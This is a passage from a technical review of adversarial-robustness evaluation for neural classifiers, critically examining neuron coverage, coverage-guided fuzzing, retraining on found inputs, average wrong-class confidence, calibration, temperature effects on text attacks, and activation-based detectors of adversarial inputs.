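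The coverage-only results still count against using coverage as a guide to errors. These changes were designed only to increase coverage, yet on two of the three datasets they caused fewer errors than random noise did. Piat and colleagues used their own coverage measure and did not report how much it rose, so a larger rise might have caused more errors.

Yan and colleagues instead limited how much a gradient-based attack could change coverage. The attack still succeeded almost every time on all eight of their networks. Adding a second aim therefore does not always weaken an attack, and an attack does not need to raise coverage to cause errors.

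These experiments give little reason to expect that raising coverage will produce more adversarial examples, but they do not establish that coverage prevents them. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly describe their result as "a lack of correlation, not causation", and they do not call NC useless. They warn only against making it the objective of a search without checking what else gets worse.

### Coverage-guided search and gradient attacks

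Testers choosing a tool need to know whether coverage-guided search finds more errors than other methods. Yan and colleagues compared PGD with DeepHunter, a program that repeatedly blurs, rotates, brightens or otherwise alters images and uses coverage to guide its search. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight networks.

PGD caused errors on at least 99.8% of the images for seven of the networks, compared with 61.7% to 94.4% for DeepHunter. The exception was VGG-16, where DeepHunter succeeded on 94.4% of the images and PGD on 88.7%. DeepHunter also made much larger changes. On SVHN, its largest change to a pixel averaged about 0.7, compared with 0.031 for PGD. That comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepHunter, because moving or rotating a picture changes many pixels a lot without making it harder to recognise.

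In a replication, Yang and colleagues added a larger network and a dataset of higher-resolution images. They again found that gradient-based methods uncovered more defects.

Neither study isolates the effect of coverage, because PGD and DeepHunter also change images in different ways, and only PGD uses gradients, which give it direct information about how to cause an error. Isolating coverage requires running the same search with and without it. The language-model test described earlier did this, and coverage guidance found more errors than random edits. Coverage may therefore be better than no guidance but worse than gradients.

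### Retraining on the inputs found

When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, developers can correct the faulty code. A neural network has no faulty line to correct, so developers retrain it on the inputs that caused errors. Dong and colleagues concluded from their 100 networks that this retraining does not necessarily make a network more robust.

Yan and colleagues retrained one copy of each network on coverage-guided examples and another with PGD adversarial training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the eight networks.

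| Network | Retraining | Clean images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided | +0.1 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | PGD | −1.1 | +3.4 | +19.2 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| First SVHN network | Coverage-guided | +4.3 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| First SVHN network | PGD | −3.9 | −4.8 | +46.6 |

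Retraining on coverage-guided images gave almost no protection against PGD. Adversarial training with PGD protected substantially against it, but did not generally fix the errors that coverage-guided search found. This training lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided images for all five CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks.

Much of that fall may be unrelated to coverage. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and on the first SVHN network the two falls were similar, at 3.9 and 4.8 points. Coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on clean images by 4.3 points, so its gain also looks less specific.

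The coverage-guided images in this test must also have been much easier to classify than those in the search comparison. Before retraining, LeNet-5 classified about 90% of them correctly, whereas it had misclassified 84.3% of DeepHunter's images in the search comparison. The retraining results may therefore not apply to the hardest images that a coverage-guided search can find.

Yan and colleagues attributed the lack of mutual protection to differences in how coverage-guided and gradient-based methods alter images. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting coverage-guided methods to differentiable transformations, which gradient-based methods also use. Adversarial training with gradient-based examples still did not repair the defects, so non-differentiable transformations cannot be the whole explanation. A network can evidently be robust to small pixel changes but fragile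 under other alterations. This is a reason to test with several kinds of change, which can be done without measuring coverage.

Yang and colleagues also found that inputs that raised coverage were no better for retraining than other inputs that caused errors. Pavlitskaya and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their person detector. They altered photographs and retrained the detector on those that sharply reduced its precision. For some versions, they used only photographs whose alteration had also raised coverage.

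| Altered photographs used for retraining | Coverage had to rise | No coverage requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, such as brightness and cropping | +60.3% | +63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | +63.5% | +67.2% |

The figures are relative improvements in precision on adversarial photographs. The versions without a coverage requirement did slightly better, but the difference may be due to chance, since there were only two such versions for each type of change, compared with eight that used coverage. The requirement also keeps some errors out of the training set, so the detector may have had fewer examples to learn from.

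Part of the improvement probably came from extra training data. Precision on clean photographs rose by about 26% in relative terms with or without the coverage requirement, and the added photographs came from a third of the dataset that the original detector had never trained on.

The choice of coverage criterion also seems to matter little. *FuzzInsight* (2026) describes retraining image classifiers on errors found by searches that each used a different criterion. Robustness rose substantially in every case, with only modest differences between criteria. The test inputs came from the same kind of search as the training inputs, so these gains may not carry over to gradient-based attacks.

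### Training a network for higher coverage

Piat and colleagues also built coverage into the training objective. They reasoned that attackers might exploit neurons left unused during training. If so, making every neuron respond across its whole range should prevent this.

Their measure compares the distribution of a neuron's totals, before the ReLU, with a uniform distribution over that neuron's range. Coverage is highest when the totals spread evenly across the range, so the idea is close to k-multisection coverage (KMNC). KMNC jumps whenever an input reaches a new section of the range, which makes it hard to optimise, whereas the new measure changes smoothly and so has usable gradients. During training, the network minimises

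classification loss − ν × coverage,

where a larger ν gives coverage more weight. The results below use ν = 100.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Training for coverage | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 24% | 47% | 88% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 27% | 35% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 7% | 18% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 13% | 28% | 71% |
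| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 14% | 14% | 74% |

Training for coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD attacks, but under Carlini–Wagner attacks it helped only on SVHN. It also made the networks more vulnerable to images altered solely to raise coverage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on such images was 58% for the network trained for coverage and 81% for the ordinary network. These results contradict Piat and colleagues' statement that every measure of adversarial robustness improved slightly. Their overall conclusion, that coverage has no clear link with robustness or with the effectiveness of attacks, fits the data better.

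The attacks may also have been weak. The adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network classified 91% of the PGD images correctly but only 86% of the clean ones. Accuracy under attack should never be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so something in the attack or the test did not work properly. The gain from coverage training might shrink under AutoAttack.

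Even a real gain might not be due to higher coverage. Piat and colleagues set each neuron's range after giving the network random starting weights. If that range then stayed fixed, the network could raise coverage by rescaling its neurons to fill more of the range, without changing any of its answers. Piat and colleagues suggest that the coverage term acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages fitting the training data too closely. A comparison with other regularisers would show whether coverage contributes anything they do not.

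Combining coverage with adversarial training did not help either. On SVHN, a network trained on examples from PGD with a coverage term was 65% accurate under ordinary PGD, compared with 88% for one trained on plain PGD examples. The coverage term made the training attack much weaker, which is enough to explain the difference.

### Choosing inputs by loss

Developers who test a network to make it more robust could choose retraining inputs by how much those inputs are likely to improve robustness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, did this by measuring the loss instead of coverage. As in adversarial training, they looked for inputs near a maximum of the loss.

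Their measure, first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation limit. For the ℓ∞ distance, it is

FOL = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and g the gradient of the loss at x′. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1 and g is (2, −1). An attack that has changed only the first pixel, by +0.1, has an FOL of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If it also changes the second pixel by −0.1, FOL falls to 0, because neither pixel can move any further in the direction that raises the loss.

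For the ℓ2 distance, the paper uses ε‖g‖₂ and omits the second term. This is correct only when the image has not yet been changed or the change is perpendicular to the gradient. An image at the edge of the permitted region could therefore have a high FOL even with no room left to raise the loss.

Wang and colleagues compared a search guided by FOL with ADAPT, a search guided by coverage. They ran each search for 20 minutes, retrained the network on the results, and measured the gain in its accuracy on FGSM and PGD images.

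| Dataset | FOL-guided search | Coverage-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

Across searches of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, the average gain was 39.67% with FOL and 24.79% with coverage, although the FOL search produced about a quarter fewer inputs. Fashion-MNIST accounts for much of the difference, but FOL did better on every dataset for every search length. The paper's headline figure, a robustness improvement 50.65% higher than the previous best method's, comes from a comparison with DeepGini, which selects inputs on which the network's probabilities are most evenly divided and does not use coverage.

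The gains probably overestimate robustness. Wang and colleagues appear to have made the FGSM and PGD images once, for the original network, so a retrained network may still fail under a fresh attack. In a related test on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell only from 90.39% to 90.13%, whereas effective adversarial training usually lowers it by several points. The comparison may also favour FOL, because a search guided by the loss is likely to produce images similar to those in the test.

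Networks retrained on FGSM and PGD images were also about 19 to 26 points less accurate on inputs from the coverage-guided tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT than on the attack images, a gap similar to the one Yan and colleagues found. Selecting inputs by loss seems to prepare a network for gradient-based attacks better than selecting them by coverage, but other kinds of change still need to be tested.

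## Wrong-class confidence as a sign of robustness

Wrong-class confidence is more closely tied to adversarial errors than coverage is, because it comes from the output probabilities that decide the network's answer. The case for treating it as a sign of robustness starts from the early observation that easily fooled networks were often almost certain of their wrong answers.

Besides the three MNIST networks described at the start, Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates and average confidence under FGSM for three others. The perturbation limit was 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Five of the six were maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

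| Network | Images misclassified | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shallow classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout, trained with uniform random noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, maxout, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, maxout, trained with random shifts of full size | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, maxout, adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout | 87.15% | 96.6% |

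The four MNIST maxout networks rank in the same order by confidence as by error rate. Three of them are almost tied on both measures, so the main contrast is between one adversarially trained network and the other three. The shallow classifier does not fit this pattern.

The 17.9% figure is also slightly too favourable. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. An attack made for a network should fool it at least as often as one made for another network, so the direct FGSM attack missed some possible errors.

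### DEEPSEC and Carlini's criticisms

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform that re-implemented many attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them through a single interface. It reported average wrong-class confidence (ACAC) alongside each attack's success rate. Dong, Guo, Yang and their colleagues used ACAC in the studies described earlier.

Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the platform's results badly misrepresented both attacks and defences. Several of the criticisms apply to the adversarial examples used to calculate ACAC, though none concern its formula.

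The most serious problem is that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. ACAC calculated this way measures how a defended network responds to an attack on a different network. An attacker with access to the defended network might find examples that it misclassifies with much higher confidence. This problem does not affect comparisons between attacks on the undefended network.

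Faulty attack implementations do make the averages less reliable. With a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST, DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% with the same network. DEEPSEC's JSMA succeeded on 76%, compared with 95% for the official code. When a faulty attack fails on an image that a correct one would have changed successfully, the average leaves out that image.

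DEEPSEC also reported no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two runs would differ by 19 points or more about one time in 20. ACAC probably varies between runs too, since each run succeeds on different images.

Another criticism is that the success rates came from different sets of images. DEEPSEC tested a defended network only on adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended one. LLC, a one-step attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely, had 134 such examples, and 39% of them fooled the defended network. ILLC, its iterative version, had 1,000, and 16.3% of them did. LLC's higher rate makes it look stronger, although it produced only about 52 errors and ILLC produced 163. Any average confidence over those errors would also cover different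 images.

Finally, some of DEEPSEC's perturbation limits were as high as 0.6, and a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey. A plain grey image has no correct class, so the network's confidence in its answer can't be counted as confidence in a wrong class.

### How the attack determines confidence

An attack's stopping rule affects ACAC even when the attack is implemented correctly. Suppose a network scores "coat" 3 points below "shirt" on a clean image, and every 0.01 of well-chosen perturbation raises "coat" by 1 point relative to "shirt". If the other classes have negligible probability, the network's answer changes from "shirt" to "coat" at a perturbation of 0.03.

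| Attack | Size of change | "Coat" logit minus "shirt" logit | Confidence in "coat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops just past the boundary | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Keeps raising the loss, limit 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Keeps raising the loss, limit 0.06 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Keeps raising the loss, limit 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.999 |

The network and the image are the same in every row. The Carlini–Wagner attack even lets the attacker set the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the others before the attack counts as successful. When only two classes matter, a margin of 0 gives a confidence of about 0.5, and a margin of 5 gives at least 0.993. The attacker can therefore largely choose the ACAC.

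In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues observed these stages in small trained networks. They ran FGSM at increasing limits and treated the results as successive steps of a single attack. Up to a limit of about 0.1, the attack mainly lowered the probability of the correct class until the prediction changed. Beyond that, it mainly raised confidence in the wrong class.

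The best reason to expect lower ACAC in robust networks is that their errors lie farther from the clean image, which leaves an attacker less room to raise confidence after causing one. In the shirt example, suppose a second network starts with the same gap of 3 points, but the same perturbation closes the gap only a third as fast. Its answer changes at 0.09, and an attack at the full limit of 0.1 reaches a confidence of only 0.58, compared with 0.999 for the first network.

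This reasoning holds only if both networks face the same attack under the same limit and have comparable logits. As shown earlier, a different temperature could hide or reverse the difference between them.

### Averages over different images

Because ACAC excludes failed attacks, the averages for two models usually cover different images. In this example, the same attack runs on five images. Each number is the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

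| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Attack failed |
| 4 | 0.60 | Attack failed |
| 5 | 0.55 | Attack failed |
| ACAC | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Model B resists three attacks that fool model A, and it is less confident than A in the wrong class on the two images that fool both models. B still has a higher ACAC because ACAC averages wrong-class confidence over successful attacks only, and A's average includes its three least confident errors, which B avoids.

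Errors just past the decision boundary have low confidence and take only a small improvement to prevent, so a real defence is likely to remove them first. The remaining errors would then have higher average confidence, even if the defence had not changed any of them.

One remedy is to average wrong-class confidence only over images that fool both models. In the example, that gives 0.925 for A and 0.85 for B, which ranks the models correctly. But it discards three of A's five errors and leaves nothing to compare if B resists every attack.

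### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group.

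Good calibration does not make a classifier accurate or robust. A classifier that assigned a probability of 10% to each of ten equally common classes would have an ECE of 0 but would be right only a tenth of the time.

The strongest evidence linking confidence to robustness comes from Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and added a model without adversarial training for each architecture. They recorded confidence on clean images, PGD images and images from Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

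They define overconfidence as average confidence in wrong predictions and underconfidence as the average shortfall from 100% in correct ones. On a set of successful adversarial examples, overconfidence is the same thing as ACAC. The two quantities are linked to calibration by the identity

mean confidence − accuracy = (overconfidence × error rate) − (underconfidence × accuracy).

The ECE is always at least as large as the size of this difference. If an attack fools a network on every image, accuracy is zero and the ECE equals ACAC. Grabinski and colleagues therefore warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%.

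The robust models were consistently less overconfident than the ordinary ones. Under PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks had a more favourable balance between the two. Average calibration error on CIFAR-10 also differed greatly between the ordinary and robust networks.

| CIFAR-10 models | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
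|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The size of this difference is doubtful, because an ECE of 0.67 is far too high for ordinary networks on clean images under the usual definition. In any band, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the sum of their shortfalls from 1, so a network with 95% accuracy and 95% average confidence can have an ECE of at most 0.10. The paper's general formula raises each gap to a power p before averaging, and a high p gives most weight to the largest gaps, which might explain such values. The direction of the difference still agrees with the separate results on overconfidence.

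### What the comparison leaves open

Grabinski and colleagues' study mostly compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, so it has the same weakness as the NCCR test. Some of the robust models, but none of the ordinary ones, were also trained on extra data.

Four CIFAR-10 models, two robust and two ordinary, had much lower confidence than the rest in both their correct and incorrect answers. They shared two unusual designs, one that normalises features and final-layer weights and one that combines three pretrained networks. Since the ordinary models had low confidence too, the designs must have lowered confidence without adversarial training.

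The Square Attack results are a bigger problem for the usual interpretation. The ordinary networks classified as many of these images correctly as the robust networks did, and sometimes more, but were still more overconfident, so lower confidence did not go with higher accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks may overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in training. Square Attack may also have been too weak to separate the two groups.

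They found too few robust ImageNet models to generalise about large images. They also limit their conclusion by saying that adversarially trained models are less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarial training penalises confident errors heavily. Cross-entropy loss is 1.4 when a network assigns the correct class a probability of 25%, but 6.9 when it assigns only 0.1%. A network that cannot avoid errors on attacked training images can therefore reduce its loss by becoming less confident.

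For example, suppose a two-class network gets 40% of its attacked training images wrong and cannot tell which ones. If it gives its chosen class the same probability q every time, its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at q = 0.99. An ordinary network trained on clean images classifies nearly all of them correctly by the end of training, so its loss keeps falling as q approaches 1.

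The same calculation suggests that ACAC could rank adversarially trained networks in the wrong order. A network that got only 20% of the attacked images wrong would settle at q = 0.8, making it both more robust than the first network and more confident in its errors. This is an extreme case, because real networks can partly distinguish the images they are likely to misclassify. But it shows that even if ACAC differs between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the same pattern need not hold among the adversarially trained ones.

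In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about training by a different method. They studied attackers who want to change a model's uncertainty, whether or not its answer changes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. Their "uncertainty span" is the range of entropies an attacker can produce within the perturbation limit.

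According to a theoretical analysis, adversarial training makes outputs less confident than the true class probabilities would justify and narrows the uncertainty span. Tests on RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support this. Adversarial training therefore makes confidence harder to manipulate. However, the low confidence is partly a side effect of training, and it does not measure how many images the model still gets wrong.

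An attack can also greatly change a network's confidence without changing its answer. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions. In its example, a network correctly identifies a Samoyed dog both before and after the attack, but its confidence falls from 40.1% to 2.3%. The paper argues that adversarial training mostly corrects overconfident errors and neglects underconfident correct answers.

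### Confidence and accuracy moving separately

Li and colleagues changed several parts of a network and recorded both accuracy and confidence under FGSM. In one experiment, they replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class, so the probabilities no longer had to add up to 1. This lowered the network's confidence and, under weak attacks, slowed its loss of accuracy. At perturbation limits above 0.1, however, it was less accurate than the network with softmax.

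Confidence from the two designs is not strictly comparable, because the modified network can give every class a low probability. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by varying only weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay had a clear relationship with confidence under attack, but its relationship with accuracy was inconclusive.

A third comparison was between two redesigned output layers that differ mainly in whether one set of constants is fixed or learned. The version with learned constants was slightly more accurate on adversarial examples and much more confident. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack, FGSM, to keep the contrasts visible, so none of these results establishes how robust the networks were to stronger attacks.

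They rank classifiers by accuracy first and then by confidence. They call a classifier "reliable" if it has high accuracy and low confidence on adversarial examples, and "misleading" if it has low accuracy and high confidence. Classifiers with high accuracy and high confidence rank best, and misleading ones rank worst. Confidence alone could not distinguish these two categories because it is high in both.

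More recent work on adversarial training finds the same separation with stronger attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares many methods under common conditions, including AutoAttack, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. It evaluates how well each network would perform if it could abstain when its uncertainty was too high. This depends on whether the network's errors have higher uncertainty than its correct answers, and average wrong-class confidence does not measure that.

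Several methods raised robust accuracy but made this ordering worse. A network trained with one of them would make fewer errors under attack, but more of the remaining errors could get past the uncertainty threshold. Reports that give only robust accuracy would not show this problem.

Sournac and colleagues also designed a training method that targets uncertainty directly. Instead of logits, the network outputs a positive amount αᵢ for each class, and the class's probability is αᵢ divided by the total. Amounts of 2, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 200, 100 and 100, but the larger total represents stronger evidence. Training uses an attack to find the input change that most alters the logarithms of these amounts, and the network learns to keep them stable. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, each class's probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.22.

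In their tests, this method improved the overall balance between robustness and uncertainty. This is further evidence that the two can improve separately, because the method adds an explicit objective that ordinary adversarial training lacks.

Researchers have begun to seek guarantees for calibration under attack as well. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the calibration error in each confidence band and tests these bounds on vision transformers of three sizes, using 11 medical image datasets and five types of attack. For example, a bound of 0.1 in a band with an average confidence of 85% would mean that accuracy in that band is at least 75%.

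If a model were calibrated in this way on attacked inputs, its average confidence over all of those inputs would equal its accuracy under that attack. Higher confidence would then mean greater robustness, which is the opposite of the usual interpretation of ACAC. However, we couldn't assume that a new model was calibrated this way without first attacking it and checking its answers.

### Changing only the temperature

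The networks compared so far differed in their weights or design. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports a cleaner experiment, in which Raina, Tan and colleagues changed only the temperature of a trained classifier. As shown earlier, this changes neither the classifier's answers nor its true robustness.

The experiments tested four text attacks on DeBERTa, a transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. The original classifier and its copies all had a clean accuracy of 88.96%.

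| Version | Mean confidence on adversarial inputs | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.04% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Very low temperature | 99.95% | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Very high temperature | 50.00% | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |

The last four columns give accuracy under each attack. The confidence figures come from PWWS examples. Lowering the temperature raised confidence to almost 100% and tripled the measured accuracy under TextFooler. Taken at face value, these accuracies make high confidence in errors look like a sign of robustness.

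The attacks failed because they rely on small changes in confidence. TextFooler estimates each word's importance by deleting it and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class falls. It then tries replacing the most important words first.

Suppose the logits for a review differ by 4, so the classifier's confidence is 0.982. Deleting one word reduces the difference to 3 and the confidence to 0.953, while deleting a different word instead reduces them to 2 and 0.881. The attack correctly ranks the second word as more important. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences are 40, 30 and 20, and a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds all three probabilities to 1, so both words appear to have no importance.

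Raina and colleagues checked this by comparing the word rankings for the original and overconfident versions. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where identical rankings would give 1. They attribute the difference to a noisy signal. For TextFooler, the noise probably comes mainly from rounding, because with two classes and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would not change the ranking.

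An attacker can overcome this obstacle by recalibrating a copy of the classifier. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the correct classes the highest likelihood on a separate set of labelled reviews. They ran the attacks on the recalibrated copy and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident version. The two versions always predict the same class, so a text misclassified by one is also misclassified by the other.

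Under TextFooler, accuracy fell from 54.35% to 17.82%, exactly the original figure. It also returned to the original figure under BAE, and came within 0.03 points of it under PWWS. The largest remaining gain was under DeepWordBug, where 1.53 points of an apparent 45.49-point gain were left.

Very low confidence also made the classifier look more robust, especially under DeepWordBug. The effect was much larger on AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes, where accuracy under TextFooler was 31.63% for the original classifier, 59.17% at very high temperature and 84.79% at very low temperature.

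Standard recalibration did not correct the underconfident film-review classifier because it failed to find a suitable temperature. Searching directly for the temperature at which attacks were most effective worked better. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82% and lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.18% to 21.98%.

Developers can create the same problem by accident. One adversarial training method in the study rescales every training update to the same size. The resulting classifier had an average confidence of 99.91% on adversarial inputs. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but fell to 18.36% after recalibration. When Raina and colleagues removed the rescaling step, average confidence on adversarial inputs dropped to 86.16%, close to that of the original classifier.

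Replaying attacks from another model, as DEEPSEC did, would not have revealed the problem. This classifier was 52.47% accurate on TextFooler examples made for the original classifier, nearly three times its accuracy after recalibration.

Training at a temperature of 200, however, raised accuracy after recalibration from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. This training pushes the logits farther apart, so the classifier is likely to be extremely confident when it runs at the normal temperature of 1. If so, it would be both more resistant to these attacks and more confident in its errors than the baseline classifier. The study covers only encoder models such as DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, so its results may not apply to larger generative models.

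## Using activations and confidence to detect adversarial inputs

A detector examines one input at a time and helps decide whether to trust the network's answer. It works with a single network, so its developer can set a threshold using that network's own scores. Differences in scale between networks therefore matter less, as in the paired comparisons described earlier.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

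Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold reduces the false positive rate but usually lowers the detection rate too.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of adversarial inputs flagged against the fraction of clean inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

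For example, suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four adversarial images score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four adversarial images but also flags one clean image. A threshold of 6.5 flags no clean images but catches only two adversarial ones. The adversarial image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 clean-adversarial pairs, so the AUC is 87.5%.

Neither the AUC nor the two rates depend on how common adversarial inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among a million inputs, the expected results are:

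| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 950 | 50 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In an experiment with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Catching every attack would barely raise the 2% figure, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms correct. So when attacks are rare, the false positive rate matters more than the last few percentage points of the detection rate.

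### Surprise adequacy

Attacks change a network's activations, so one way to detect them is to look for activations unlike those the training data produced. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed two scores for this in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. The surprise coverage measures described earlier are based on the same scores.

Both scores require running the training set through the network and storing the activations that each image produces. The likelihood-based score for a new image uses only the training images that the network put in the same class. It is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of their activations around those of the new image, so an image whose activations lie in a sparse area has a high score.

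The distance-based score is a ratio of two distances:

1. Find the training image of the predicted class whose activations are closest to the new image's, and call the distance between them a.
2. Starting from that training image, find the closest training image of any other class, and call that distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose a network classifies a new image as a coat, and the image's activations are 0.5 away from those of the nearest training coat. If that training coat's activations are 1.0 away from those of the nearest training image of another class, the score is 0.5. An ordinary coat 0.1 away from the same training coat would score 0.1.

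Kim and colleagues tested the scores on an MNIST digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.27% accuracy. For each of five attacks, they fitted a simple classifier to the scores of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 more of each. The distance-based score over all neurons gave AUCs between 97.0% and 99.4% on MNIST. Results on CIFAR-10 were lower and depended heavily on the layer.

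| CIFAR-10, AUC | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all neurons | 76.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Distance, deepest layer | 70.4% | 70.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Likelihood, first pooling layer | 93.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| Likelihood, third pooling layer | 63.5% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 67.6% | 56.2% |

BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps. The likelihood score from the third pooling layer detects BIM-B almost perfectly but is close to chance on BIM-A. An attack's stopping rule therefore affects activation-based detection as strongly as it affects confidence in the wrong class.

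On MNIST, the likelihood score from the last hidden layer had an AUC of only 38.0% for detecting the Carlini–Wagner attack, meaning that adversarial images usually scored as less surprising than clean ones.

These results probably overstate how well the scores would work in practice. Each detector was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on, and choosing the best layer for each attack requires knowing the attack in advance. Some false alarms may be useful, because the network also made more errors on clean images with high surprise scores.

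### A run-time monitor based on activation ranges

In *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) turned coverage criteria into a monitor that checks each input as the network processes it. The simplest version adapts neuron boundary coverage (NBC) by giving each class its own activation ranges.

The developer first selects training images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.9. For each class, the monitor stores every neuron's lowest and highest output on those images. Together these ranges form the class's signature. When a new image arrives, the monitor looks up the signature of the predicted class and counts the neurons whose outputs fall outside their ranges. If that number is η, the monitor's own confidence score is

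c = 2^(−η/τ),

where τ is a tolerance chosen for each class. The monitor rejects the image if c is below 0.5, which happens when η exceeds τ.

In one example with a tolerance of 10, a genuine 8 had two neurons outside their ranges, so its score was 0.87. An adversarial image that the network classified as a 6 had 63 neurons outside their ranges and scored 0.01. This low score indicated a problem even though the network's softmax confidence in the wrong answer was 0.918.

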